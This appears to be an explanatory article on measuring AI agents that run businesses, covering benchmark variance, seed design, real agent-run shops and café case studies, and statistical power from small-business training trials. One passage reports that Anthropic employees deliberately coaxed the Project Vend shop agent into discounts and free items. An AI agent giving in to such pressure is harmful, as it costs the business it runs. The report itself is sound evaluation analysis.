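| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | $75,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $33,000 |
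| Grok 4.20 | 3 | $0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs ended in bankruptcy around day 190. Ranking by the best run leaves out those failures and inflates the score, as any best-of-three rule does. If the model survives one run in three on average, a best-of-three table will show a success 70% of the time and a zero otherwise.

Some models' ranks depend on how the runs are summarized. If bankruptcies count as zero, GPT-5.6 Sol averages $3.77 million. Claude Fable 5 must average at least $4.2 million because a second of its runs survived, and the top four models keep their order. Ranked by median, GPT-5.6 Sol scores zero and falls behind the eight models that finished at least two of their three runs. An investor in fifty such companies might care about the average, while someone with only one company would look first at the bankruptcies.

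Three runs are also too few to estimate the bankruptcy rate well. If an agent goes bankrupt in two of three runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true bankruptcy rate is 9% to 99%. Qwen 3.7 Max survived all three runs, but its true rate could still be as high as 63%. Claude Fable 5 had a bankruptcy rate of one in three, and GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of two in three. It would take about 34 runs of each agent to detect a difference of that size with 80% power.

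Every model finished below the $15.76 million reached by a simple program that follows fixed rules and uses no language model. The program sets its prices once, concentrates on one group of customers, spends fixed amounts on product development and advertising, and adjusts capacity to recent use. Chen and colleagues chose this version from 24 they tried on the same seed, so part of its result may come from fitting the rules to that particular sequence of events.

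The program also advertised on the channel with the highest yield in the simulator's own table, which the agents didn't have. They had to work out the best channel from sales data. The comparison still shows that a fixed plan can do well in this simulated market, but not that an owner without the table could have picked that plan in advance. A fairer test would choose the program's rules on one set of seeds, test them on another, and have the program learn about the channels from the same data as the agents.

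The software around a model affects the score too. Most results come from a minimal program that gives the model a command line and a memory file and clears its other history each simulated week. Chen and colleagues also ran Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, two commercial coding agents. Both models took fewer steps per simulated day and did worse than with the minimal program. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is the coding agents' built-in instructions, which were written for software engineering. An owner who uses the same model in another product therefore can't assume the same profit.

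### The cost of a reliable comparison

GPT-5.6 Sol's three results, $11.31 million, zero and zero, make a useful worked example. Their mean is $3.77 million. The first result is $7.54 million above it and the others are $3.77 million below, so the standard deviation is

√[(7.54² + 3.77² + 3.77²) / 2] ≈ $6.5 million.

The coefficient of variation is about 1.73. If a new version of the agent doubled the average, the difference would be $3.77 million, or d = 0.58, and detecting it would take 47 runs per agent by the 15.7/d² rule. A 20% gain would give a d of only 0.115 and take about 1,180 runs per agent.

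GPT-5.6 Sol's best run cost $153 in fees. At that price, 47 runs would cost about $7,200 per agent and 1,180 runs about $181,000, and comparing two agents would double those amounts. The actual cost would probably be lower, because bankrupt runs stop early. The model's three runs lasted 294 days on average, so if fees grow in proportion to the days played, an average run costs about $90, and 1,180 runs would cost about $106,000 per agent.

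All of these figures depend on a standard deviation estimated from only three numbers. If the results followed a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation would run from $3.4 million to $41 million. The number of runs is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so the estimate of 47 could be as low as 13 or as high as about 1,900.

Two bankruptcies and one gain of $11.31 million don't look like results from a normal distribution. It may be more realistic to assume that each run either earns that amount or fails. If the chance of success is one half, the coefficient of variation is 1 and detecting a doubled average takes about 16 runs per agent. If the chance is one in ten, the coefficient is 3 and it takes about 141 runs. One success in three runs would be unsurprising in either case, with a probability of 38% in the first and 24% in the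 second. A developer could estimate the failure rate from 20 or 30 initial runs before deciding how large the main experiment should be.

CEO-Bench publishes a spread that is slightly too small for estimating how much future runs would vary. It gives GPT-5.6 Sol's survival time as 294 days, plus or minus 146. The 146 fits only if the calculation divides the sum of the squared deviations by three, the number of runs. Dividing by two, as is usual for this kind of estimate from a small sample, gives 178 days.

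### Variation from the agent and from the market

Profit can differ between runs because the agent makes different choices or because the simulator makes different random draws for demand, delays and competitors. If σ_A² is the variance from the agent and σ_E² the variance from the environment, the between-run variance is their sum:

σ² = σ_A² + σ_E².

A seed fixes the simulator's random draws but not the agent's. Running one agent repeatedly on one seed therefore measures the variance due to the agent (σ_A²) under those conditions, but gives no information about the variance due to the environment (σ_E²). All the CEO-Bench runs used seed 42. GPT-5.6 Sol's company made a lot of money once and failed twice in what began as the same market, so the difference in results must have started with the agent's choices. The $6.5 million standard deviation doesn't include the variation that a different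 economy or a more aggressive competitor would add.

More runs on the same seed wouldn't fill that gap. If an experiment uses K seeds with m runs on each, the variance of the overall average is

σ_E²/K + σ_A²/(Km).

Suppose the small online shop's between-run standard deviation of about $900 combines $850 from the agent and $300 from the market (850² + 300² ≈ 900²). The average of a hundred runs on a hundred different seeds would typically be within $90 of the truth. A hundred runs on one seed would still miss it by about $310, because the market's effect is the same in every run and never averages out. To estimate average profit on a fixed budget, it is better to use a new seed for each run.

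Estimating the size of each share requires some repeated runs. A developer could run an agent twice on each of ten seeds. Because both runs on a seed face the same draws, half the average squared difference between them estimates σ_A². The variance of the ten seed averages, minus half of σ_A², estimates σ_E². In CEO-Bench, at $153 a run, this would cost about $3,000 and would help in planning every later comparison.

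Setting a seed is not enough to keep the market the same across runs. If a simulator takes all its random numbers from one list, an agent that orders one extra market report uses up a number and changes the numbers used for every later event. CEO-Bench avoids this with a separate random generator for each component. On a given seed, an agent that keeps paying for market research discovers new customer groups in the same order, whatever else it does. Runs can still differ within a component, for example if a company with more customers needs more random numbers, and later events also depend on the agent's earlier decisions.

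The suppliers in Vending-Bench are another source of variation. A language model writes their emails in reply to the agent's, so the agent may get different offers in two runs that differ by only a sentence. It is debatable whether to attribute this variation to the agent or to the market. An owner can estimate the total spread across runs without deciding, but fixing the random seed for the weather and the customers won't make the negotiations repeat.

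### Comparing agents on the same random draws

When two agents face the same seeds, a generous market raises both profits and partly cancels out of the difference. If A and B are the two profits, each with variance σ², and ρ is their correlation across seeds, then

Var(A − B) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

This gives the factor of 1 − ρ by which shared seeds reduce the number of runs.

If each seed shifts both agents' results by the same amount and the agents' own choices are independent, the correlation ρ between their results is σ_E²/(σ_A² + σ_E²). In the shop where the agent contributes $850 of variation (σ_A) and the market $300 (σ_E), ρ is 0.11, so detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take 56 runs per agent instead of 63. Swapping the two figures raises ρ to 0.89 and reduces the number of runs to about 7. Shared seeds are most useful when the agents vary little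 and the market varies a lot, and CEO-Bench so far looks like the opposite case.

A seed may also suit one agent better than another. A sudden rise in demand helps a company with spare computing capacity but can damage one whose service overloads. In such a market, two agents' results may even be negatively correlated, and the difference between them would then vary more with shared seeds than with separate ones. Every CEO-Bench model faced seed 42, so none had an easier starting market. But the ranking doesn't show whether a model manages companies well in general or has habits that happened to suit that seed.

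### From a simulated market to a real one

Even ten thousand runs would only give a precise estimate of how an agent performs in the simulator, because repeating runs does not reduce the systematic bias caused by differences between the simulator and a real market.

Some differences between these simulations and real businesses are easy to identify. CEO-Bench reduces a product to a numerical quality score because Chen and colleagues found no reliable way to evaluate proposed qualitative changes. They also left out legal compliance, security and fundraising, any of which can ruin a young company. Vending-Bench used GPT-4o to estimate how strongly customers would react to prices. An agent that charges too much for a drink in the simulator has therefore misjudged those estimates, which may not match how people respond to prices at a real machine in San Francisco.

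The designers' choices can also decide whether a strategy is profitable. In CEO-Bench, the competitor can match between 20% and 50% of the agent's accumulated improvements each time it responds. When Chen and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with weaker competitors, the company generally made more money, and removing the competitor made the task much easier. Whether heavy research spending looks wise or reckless could therefore depend on how strong the competitor is set to be. Without evidence about real competitors, an owner can't tell from the score which setting is closest to their own market.

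Simulated people can reward behaviour that real people wouldn't. Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench because a supplier played by a language model may give an agent better terms in return for unrealistic promises. They built most of CEO-Bench from explicit rules for this reason, but under such rules an agent can't benefit from an idea the designers didn't anticipate, such as selling to a kind of customer outside the 26 groups. Andon Labs based the hostile suppliers and refund demands in the second version of Vending-Bench on experience with real vending machines, so the first version was too easy in at least those respects.

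Neither benchmark has a firm standard for a good score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 a year in Vending-Bench 2, about four times GPT-6 Astra's average. That figure is not an average of results from people who tried the task. CEO-Bench's estimated ceiling of $2.2 billion is even rougher. It assumes that the company reaches all 26 groups at the highest prices they would accept, and the result is then cut by about half to allow for practical difficulties.

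CEO-Bench and Vending-Bench 2 rank Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in opposite orders. Claude Fable 5 has the best run in CEO-Bench, with $12.63 million, while Claude Opus 4.7 never finished with more than about $71,000. In Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.7 averages $10,937 and Claude Fable 5 about $5,700. Part of the reversal could be due to chance, since CEO-Bench's ranking rests on three runs, or to differences in the software around the models and possibly in their reasoning settings. It could also reflect a real difference in ability, because success with a vending machine depends on steady restocking and hard bargaining, whereas success with CEO-Bench's NovaMind depends on early investment that takes months to pay off.

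Testing which of the two simulators better predicts results in a given kind of shop would mean running several agents in both simulators and in real shops of that kind, then checking whether the agents that earned more in each simulator also earned more in the real shops. The agents would need repeated runs in the real shops too, for the same statistical reasons, and each run would take months of trading.

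## Real shops run once by an agent

Customers in a real shop spend their own money, so the results don't depend on how accurately a simulator models them. But each well-documented case is a single run, and most of the published figures come from the companies that set up the experiments.

### Project Vend

For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop and also acted as its wholesaler, without telling the agent.

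The shop lost money. Anthropic attributes the steepest fall in its net value to one purchase of metal cubes, which the agent sold for less than it had paid. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, other employees wanted cubes too, and the agent quoted prices without researching what the cubes cost. When one event accounts for so much of a month's result, the total is a poor predictor of the next month's result. Quoting prices without checking costs could easily cause losses on other goods, but the shop's net value isn't enough to tell how often.

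In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop did better and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. By then Anthropic had changed much of the experiment. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and it had customer-tracking software, a web browser and an inventory list that showed what each item had cost. A second agent acted as its chief executive and a third designed merchandise. The business had also grown from one machine to four, two in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Anthropic says there was no clear line between the phases because it kept changing the system.

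The expansion alone could have reduced the number of loss-making weeks, even if no machine was run any better, because Anthropic's profit chart combines all the locations. If one machine's weekly profits are normally distributed and average half their standard deviation, it loses money in 31% of weeks. Four such machines with independent results have four times the average profit but only twice the standard deviation, so together they lose money in 16% of weeks.

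Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was forcing the agent to check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. That is a reasonable judgement from people who watched it work, but they didn't test the change separately. Anthropic also suspects the business may have started making money in spite of the chief executive. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80%, but it also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. An owner who tracked only discounts would have seen a clear success.

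### Andon Market and its rent

Andon Labs moved on to a full-sized shop in 2026. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs' founders signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 10 April, with Luna running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna hired two assistants at $22 to $24 an hour, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which draws on a New York Times report. Luna stocked candles, books, games and branded mugs. Mistakes in the staff schedule closed the shop for several days.

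Later that month, bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a summary of a Bloomberg story, put the loss so far at about $13,000. An SFGATE reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) said that the original $100,000 was down to $60,000 by mid-September and that revenue was far below the cost of the tokens the agent used.

Rent could account for most or all of the missing $40,000, and a human manager would have owed the same rent. The fall therefore shouldn't be read as the cost of putting an AI agent in charge. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, or 94% of the fall. Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026) reports that Andon Labs had already rented the premises in March, and six months' rent would be $45,000, more than the whole fall.

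The $40,000 looks too small once wages are added. Andon Market's website lists opening hours totaling 56 a week. With one assistant on duty at a time, 22 weeks of wages would cost between $27,000 and $30,000. Rent and wages would then come to at least $65,000, before any stock, decorating or tokens. Either the profit margin on goods covered more than $25,000 of these costs, or some of the bills went to another account. The second seems more likely for a shop with so few customers. The assistants are legally employees of Andon Labs, so their pay may not come out of Luna's balance.

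The balance therefore isn't a measure of profit. It could be too high, because it may leave out wages that the business should bear, or too low, because it leaves out the value of unsold stock.

Even proper accounts would need something to compare with. Luna estimated that the shop had to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent is about $250 a day and one assistant's wages average about $184, which leaves $66 of the $500. If the $500 means sales, that $66 would cover the stock only if goods cost the shop no more than 13% of their selling price. If it means the margin after paying for the goods, the estimate is plausible, but many competent shopkeepers would struggle to reach it in a new shop's first months. Andon Labs has not run the shop with a human manager to find out how Luna compares.

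### Andon Café, a boom and a failure

In mid-April 2026 Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, managed by an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. Mona hired two baristas, dealt with suppliers and applied for permits. Within a month, two news reports had given opposite assessments of the café's results.

*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), published on 12 May, described an agent driving its café out of business. Three days later, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Both articles used real figures, but for different periods and quantities. The table compares them with two later accounts, ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* from August and Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) from November.

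| Report | Period | Money coming in | Money going out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PYMNTS | First 14 days | 44,000 kronor, about $4,660 | Not part of the "boom" figure |
| Landymore | Mid-April to about 12 May | $5,700 | Over $16,000 of a $21,000 budget |
| ynet | First months, under Gemini | $9,000 | About $38,000 |
| Tuutti | To November | Fewer than 10 purchases on most days | Token costs equal to or above revenue on many days |

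The boom was in revenue, and it probably included two unusual deals that PYMNTS describes. A customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. Together these make up 27% of the two-week total. Part of the $952 was also payment for coffees the café hadn't made yet. Subtracting the first total from the second suggests that only about $1,000 came in over roughly the next week and a half, or about $100 a day. The two sources may have counted sales slightly differently, but this is far below the $333 a day of the first two weeks.

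The café was judged a failure on a cash figure, which Landymore took from the Associated Press. The AP report, published in The Durango Herald, says that much of the money went on one-time set-up costs. PYMNTS mentions a deadline for a $13,000 deposit. If the café paid this from its budget, the deposit accounts for about four fifths of the $16,000. In that case the business had used up most of its cash, but most of what it spent would normally be returned at the end of the lease.

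Neither verdict was justified after four weeks. The August figures look worse for Mona, but they don't account for all the money. The original budget and the $9,000 in sales total only about $30,000, so at least $8,000 of the $38,000 must have come from somewhere else. Andon Labs may have put in more cash or paid some bills directly.

Andon Labs then moved Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which focused more on the finances and ordered less, according to ynet. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that unsold pastries were going to waste over the summer, so Mona stopped ordering fresh food altogether. By November the only food on sale was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. One barista said groups came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left, some saying they wouldn't come back.

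Which of the two models did better depends on the metric the owner chooses. GPT-5.5 spent less, but Gemini probably had higher sales. The spending comparison is also unfair, because the café had to buy its equipment and first supplies while Gemini was in charge, so almost any successor would have spent less.

### Other causes of the same results

The accounts show rent and set-up costs, but they don't separate the effects of the agent's work from other influences on how many people come in or what they buy.

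A shop's profit also depends on things the agent may not control, such as location. In Project Vend, a customer pointed out that the agent was selling Coke Zero for $3 next to an employee fridge that held the same drink for free. The free fridge would have hurt any manager's drink sales, but continuing to stock Coke Zero was the agent's own mistake. Andon Market had no price tags, so customers had to ask its agent, Luna, for prices over a telephone. Any lost sales that resulted should count against Luna if it chose this arrangement, but not if the founders insisted on it as part of the experiment.

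Seasons matter more for the café. Mona obtained a permit for outdoor seating, which is worth much more in Stockholm in June than in November. Even at $10 a purchase, fewer than ten purchases a day would bring in under $100, less than a third of the average in the first fortnight. Between the two periods, the weather worsened, the model changed and the pastries disappeared. Losing the pastries must have reduced sales, since the barista saw people leave, but we can't tell from the totals how much of the fall this explains.

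Over the same months the café also stopped being new. Andon Market had a similar start, with a story on the front page of The New York Times in its first month. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) guessed that its most likely source of revenue would be tourists interested in AI. Luna, the agent, seemed to agree, writing in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business* 13 days after opening that novelty brings people in once. This revenue comes from having an AI manager, regardless of how good the manager is. It would shrink if such shops became common, and as it fades, sales can fall even while the agent is improving.

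Curious visitors can also cost a shop money. Anthropic's employees tried from the start to make the shop agent misbehave, and talked it into discounts, a free bag of chips and a free tungsten cube. Few ordinary shops have customers who do this. By the second phase the employees had begun to tire of asking for deals, so some of the improvement in profit may have come from the change in their behavior.

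When people correct an agent's mistakes, its results usually look better than its own decisions would have made them. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona, the agent that ordered for the café. In its first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff explained that they would probably explode. One barista told the Swedish press that Mona would have had great difficulty managing without him there to correct its mistakes.

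Andon Market had the same kind of help. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it, while one assistant arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Dagens PS's *Kom för sent till jobbet*, Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to find the policy and consider whether the assistant was still right for the job, and people then carried out the dismissal. Another assistant told *IEEE Spectrum*, in an interview that Slashdot quotes, "It's almost like I'm running the store." Without a record of what the staff fixed or ignored, an owner can't work out how much of the revenue to credit to the agent.

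Outside factors can also make an agent's results look worse than its skill would suggest. Many Swedish companies ask for BankID, a digital identity that only a person can hold. Vedomosti reports that Mona signed a three-year fixed-price electricity contract with a supplier that didn't ask for it, instead of looking for the cheapest one. A human manager equally good at choosing suppliers would probably have paid less.

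### What one case can establish

A single case can show that something is possible. Project Vend showed that a capable language model can sell goods for less than it paid for them. Its second phase showed that agents can run a small shop through a series of profitable weeks, at least with the tools and human help those agents had.

One run is weak evidence of how often an agent fails. A clean run is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%, and a failed run is compatible with any rate above 5%. An owner who hears about one bankrupt shop therefore learns little more than that bankruptcy isn't extremely rare under those conditions. Even this assumes that the owner would have heard about the shop whatever happened to it, which is doubtful because a café that orders 120 eggs without having a stove gets more coverage than one that orders sensibly.

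Some failures are easy to attribute to the agent without statistics. The agent ordered eggs for a kitchen with no stove, and no plausible change in the market would have made that a good purchase. The total loss is harder to attribute because many causes could have produced the same number.

In September 2026, Andon Labs said that the shop and the café were both losing money, with high rent and wages, but that their quality had improved considerably with each improvement in the models. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) summarises the statement, which accompanied the release of Pion, Andon Labs' platform for running businesses with agents. The company knows the record of these shops better than anyone and may well be right, but it now has a product to promote, and its claim compares each shop only with its own past.

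### Before and after

When an owner replaces one agent with another and profit changes, several things are mixed together:

change in profit = effect of the new agent + season + fading novelty + costs that fell in only one period + luck.

Attributing the whole change to the new agent assumes that the other four terms add up to zero, which they almost certainly didn't at the café. Correcting for known items helps, for example by spreading equipment costs over the years of use and leaving out refundable deposits. But the owner still has to guess what the old agent would have earned in the new season.

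A comparison shop replaces part of that guess with data. Suppose a café loses $100 a day under its old agent and $60 a day under a new one, an apparent gain of $40. Over the same dates, a similar café nearby that kept its human manager improves by $30 a day. The estimated effect of the new agent is then only $10 a day. This method, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that both cafés would have changed by the same amount if the first had kept its old agent. An ordinary café nearby gives a reasonable estimate of the weather's effect, but not of the effect of customers losing interest in the novelty of an agent-run shop. Estimating that would require a comparison café that is also run by an agent and keeps its old model.

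The second shop also has good and bad luck of its own. Take the small online shop whose quarterly profit varies by $850 because of the agent's choices and by $300 because of the market. If each quarter's luck is independent of the last, a before-and-after difference has a standard deviation of

√[2 × (850² + 300²)] ≈ $1,275.

Subtracting the change at one similar shop removes the $300 of variation that both shops share but adds another $850 of separate variation in each quarter. The standard deviation rises to √(4 × 850²), or $1,700. Averaging the changes at about eight comparison shops brings it back down to $1,275. One comparison shop can still be worthwhile if the seasonal change is large, but the estimate will be noisy.

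### Random assignment and taking turns

A comparison is fairer if the owner opens several shops and randomly assigns an agent to manage each. Location and local competition then favour one agent only by chance. To check whether chance could explain the gap between the agents' results, the owner can list every possible assignment and count how many would have produced a gap at least as large if the agents were equally good.

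Two agents can be assigned to two shops in only two ways, and both give a gap of the same size, so the result can never be statistically significant. Six shops, three for each agent, allow 20 assignments. Even if one agent's shops earn the three highest profits, the reverse assignment would give an equally large gap, so the probability of a gap that large by chance is 2/20, or 10%. Eight shops, four for each agent, allow 70 assignments and lower the minimum probability to 2/70, about 3%. An owner who relies on random assignment alone needs at least eight shops to meet the usual 5% threshold. Rent for eight shops would be $60,000 a month at Andon Market's rate. Even then, the test would reliably detect only a very large difference, about two standard deviations or more.

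A cheaper option is a switchback experiment, in which two agents take turns running one shop and a coin toss decides who manages each period. The address and rent stay the same, and over many periods both agents get a share of good and bad weather. With four-week periods, each agent gets about six a year. By the 15.7/d² rule, that is enough to detect a difference of about 1.6 times the standard deviation between periods, provided nothing carries over from one period to the next.

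But what happens in one four-week period affects the next. Mona ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves, according to Landymore, and a successor could have used them for months without paying for any. A successor would also have to make the 300 prepaid coffees after the previous manager had been credited with the money. Customers who leave hungry and never return also reduce later managers' takings.

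Suppose a share c of each period's profit depends on what the previous manager did and the rest on the current one. If agents A and B would earn a and b when left in charge permanently, strict alternation gives

average under A − average under B = (1 − 2c)(a − b).

When c is a quarter, the experiment shows only half of the true difference between the agents. At a half it shows no difference, and above that the worse agent appears better. Choosing the agent for each period by coin toss reduces this error, because an agent then follows itself about half the time. The measured difference becomes (1 − c)(a − b) on average, which is three quarters of the true difference when c is a quarter.

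The owner can reduce carry-over further by counting the stock at each handover and valuing it at its likely sale price. Leaving out the first two weeks of every turn also helps, but it discards half the data. Effects on reputation are harder to correct for. An agent that spends its first month winning regular customers may look worse than one that raises prices and drives them away, if the regulars start spending only after the other agent has taken over. Longer turns would give such a plan time to increase sales, but six-month turns would give the owner only two results a year.

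## Trials and track records of firms run by people

The owner of one agent-run shop can't observe how much profits would vary from shop to shop if the same agent opened several. Economists have measured profits across hundreds of small businesses at a time, mostly to find out whether training the owners raises profits. They randomly choose which owners to train and later compare the average profits of the trained and untrained groups, so they face the same sample-size problem as someone comparing two agents.

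### How much small firms' profits vary

*What Are We Learning from Business Training and Entrepreneurship Evaluations* (McKenzie and Woodruff, 2012) reviews 20 evaluations of training and consulting in developing countries. The smallest businesses earned about a dollar a day, while the largest were textile companies with hundreds of employees. In the eight groups of firms with usable figures, the coefficient of variation of profit (the standard deviation divided by the mean) ranged from 0.49 to 2.69, with a median of about 1.55. In two more groups the average firm lost money, so the ratio is meaningless.

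At the median, a 25% rise in profit is a standardised difference of only 0.16, and by the 15.7/d² rule it takes about 600 firms in each group to detect it. A typical trial had 200 to 400. Poor attendance made the problem worse, because only about 65% of the owners who could have had free training turned up. The average gain in the trained group then shrinks to 65% of the gain from attending, and the number of firms needed rises by a factor of 1/0.65², or about 2.4. (A test of an agent loses power in the same way if employees ignore part of what it decides.)

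McKenzie and Woodruff calculated that a trial in Bosnia and Herzegovina had a 7% chance of detecting a 25% rise in profit, barely above the 5% false-positive rate. Profits varied most in that trial, and 39% attended the training. A trial in Sri Lanka had a 99% chance of detecting the same rise, largely because it admitted only businesses that earned less than about $43 a month, so profits varied less (the coefficient of variation was 0.49).

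These coefficients include differences between owners, trades and sizes of business, which would be smaller among copies of one agent running similar shops. Most of the researchers also had to ask owners what they earned, which adds errors that a bank statement wouldn't contain. The Sri Lankan figure may therefore be the better guide to a chain of agent-run shops, although an agent's choices can also vary widely from run to run. Even with a coefficient of 0.49, detecting a 25% difference in profit would take about 60 shops per agent.

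Larger firms can be harder to study. In the World Bank's *Fundamentally unknowable?*, McKenzie calculates that a trial with 300 African firms in each group would have a 12.9% chance of detecting a 20% rise in sales. His figures match a coefficient of variation of 3, the low end of the 3 to 4 he reports for such firms. Raising the chance of detection to 80% would take about 3,500 firms in each group, but many African countries have only 1,000 to 2,000 firms with ten or more workers.

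Most of the training trials were inconclusive because they had so little statistical power. In the Bosnian trial, training lowered profit by an estimated 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 62% fall to a 32% rise. Only one confidence interval for profit in the review excluded zero, and it ran from 6% to 80%. In the World Bank's *Reassessing the evidence for “business training doesn’t work”*, McKenzie counts one significant effect on profit and two on sales among 13 early experiments.

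In *Small business training to improve management practices in developing countries*, McKenzie (2021) combined early trials of training with newer ones and found an average gain in profits and sales of 5% to 10%. Sceptics had concluded that training didn't work, but few of the early trials could have detected a gain that small. Whether training is worth the price depends on the size of the business. To recover the cost within two years, a firm that earns a dollar a day needs a 13.7% gain from a $100 course, while one that earns $500 a month needs only about 2% from a $250 course.

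Closures can distort the averages too. In a Mexican trial, half of the businesses still in the survey had closed by 28 months after the training, so the profit comparison covered only the survivors. If training keeps weak businesses open, it can lower the survivors' average profit even though it helped.

The researchers found changes in how owners worked easier to detect than changes in profit. In almost all the trials, trained owners adopted at least some of the recommended practices, such as keeping records, even where the effect on profit was unclear. Another team studied 17 similar textile companies in India, 11 of which received intensive consulting, and collected weekly figures on quality, output and stock. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, but the team could estimate the effect on profit only indirectly.

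### Measuring the same business again

Measuring each business several times is another way to learn more from a small sample. McKenzie argues for this in *Beyond baseline and follow-up* (2012). One measurement may be enough for something stable, such as a test score, but a firm's profit in one period is a much weaker predictor of its profit in the next. McKenzie and Woodruff cite correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 between survey rounds.

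Suppose profit in each period has variance σ² and any two periods at the same shop have correlation ρ. The average over T periods then has the variance

σ²(1 + (T − 1)ρ)/T = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/T].

The second form separates a lasting part, ρ, from a temporary part that shrinks as T grows. The table gives the share of a single period's variance that remains after averaging.

| Periods averaged | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
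|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 75% |
| 5 | 20% | 44% | 60% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 55% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 30% | 50% |

In McKenzie's African example, measuring sales once before the programme and four times after it raises the power (the chance of detecting the effect) from 12.9% to 26%, assuming a correlation of 0.5. The trial would still miss the effect about three times out of four.

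When an owner judges an agent by a shop's results, the lasting part of the shop's luck includes its street and any supplier the agent happened to sign up in week one. Watching the shop for longer doesn't change either. With ρ at 0.3, averaging five quarters at one shop leaves 44% of the variance of a single quarter's result, while averaging one quarter at each of five shops leaves 20%, provided the shops' luck is independent. Under the same condition, one quarter at each of four shops leaves 25%, so it would measure the agent more precisely than watching one shop indefinitely, which leaves 30%.

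The formula assumes that quarters several years apart are as strongly correlated as consecutive ones. If the correlation fades with time, a long record is more informative than the table suggests. Watching one shop for longer also works well if the owner only wants to predict profit at that address under the same agent, because the lasting influences there are part of what the owner is predicting. An owner deciding whether to put the agent in charge of other shops needs results from more than one shop.

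In the World Bank's *Collecting more rounds of data to boost power*, McKenzie explains that three monthly profit figures contain no more information about a constant effect than one accurate total for the three months. Repeated surveys help because they cover more time or reduce memory errors. An agent's shop already has daily accounts, so it would benefit only from covering more time.

A weak correlation between periods also makes bad results likely to improve without any change. If the correlation is 0.3, a shop that falls $900 below its expected average this quarter will be only $270 below it next quarter, on average. An owner who replaced the agent after the bad quarter would see profit rise by an average of $630 even if the new agent were no better. Replacing agents only after bad quarters therefore tends to make their replacements look better than they are.

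Subtracting earlier profit from later profit can add noise to a comparison when the two are weakly correlated. If profit has variance σ² in each period and correlation ρ between periods, the difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is 1.4σ² when ρ is 0.3. McKenzie recommends ANCOVA, which uses earlier profit to predict later profit and compares how far each group departs from the prediction. With one earlier measurement and the same ρ, this lowers the variance to σ²(1 − ρ²), or 0.91σ².

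The choice of estimation method can change the conclusion of a trial. In Peru, researchers using the subtraction method first estimated that training raised sales in bad months by 30%. With ANCOVA, the estimate fell to between 5% and 7% and was no longer statistically significant.

### AI advice for business owners

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested an AI adviser with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs recruited through Facebook ads. After surveying the entrepreneurs three times, they randomly gave each one either access to the adviser, which was built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and used through WhatsApp, or a standard business guide. They surveyed everyone up to four more times over the next two months and combined weekly and monthly profits and revenues into one index.

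The average effect was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16, a width of 0.22. A simple comparison of two groups of 320, each measured once, would have given an interval about 0.31 wide. Narrowing it to 0.22 without the repeated surveys and statistical adjustments would have required about twice as many people. The result is still consistent with the adviser being useless or being as good as ordinary business training.

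A few unusually large businesses could also affect the estimate. Otis and colleagues got 0.05 when they capped the most extreme 1% of results, but −0.01 when they capped the top 5%. Capping reduces noise, but it can hide a real benefit if a few businesses get most of it.

A comparison planned in advance split the entrepreneurs by whether their businesses initially performed below or above the median. With the adviser, the weaker performers did worse by 0.09 standard deviations (interval −0.15 to −0.03), a loss of nearly 10%, and the stronger performers did better by 0.19 (−0.02 to 0.38), a gain of about 15%. The difference between the groups was 0.27 (0.06 to 0.48), so its size is very uncertain.

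The researchers also looked for differences by gender and by previous use of ChatGPT, and found none. Making three comparisons raises the odds of a significant result by chance, and they didn't adjust for that. But the p-value for the difference between weak and strong performers was 0.013, which stays below 0.05 when multiplied by three, a common correction.

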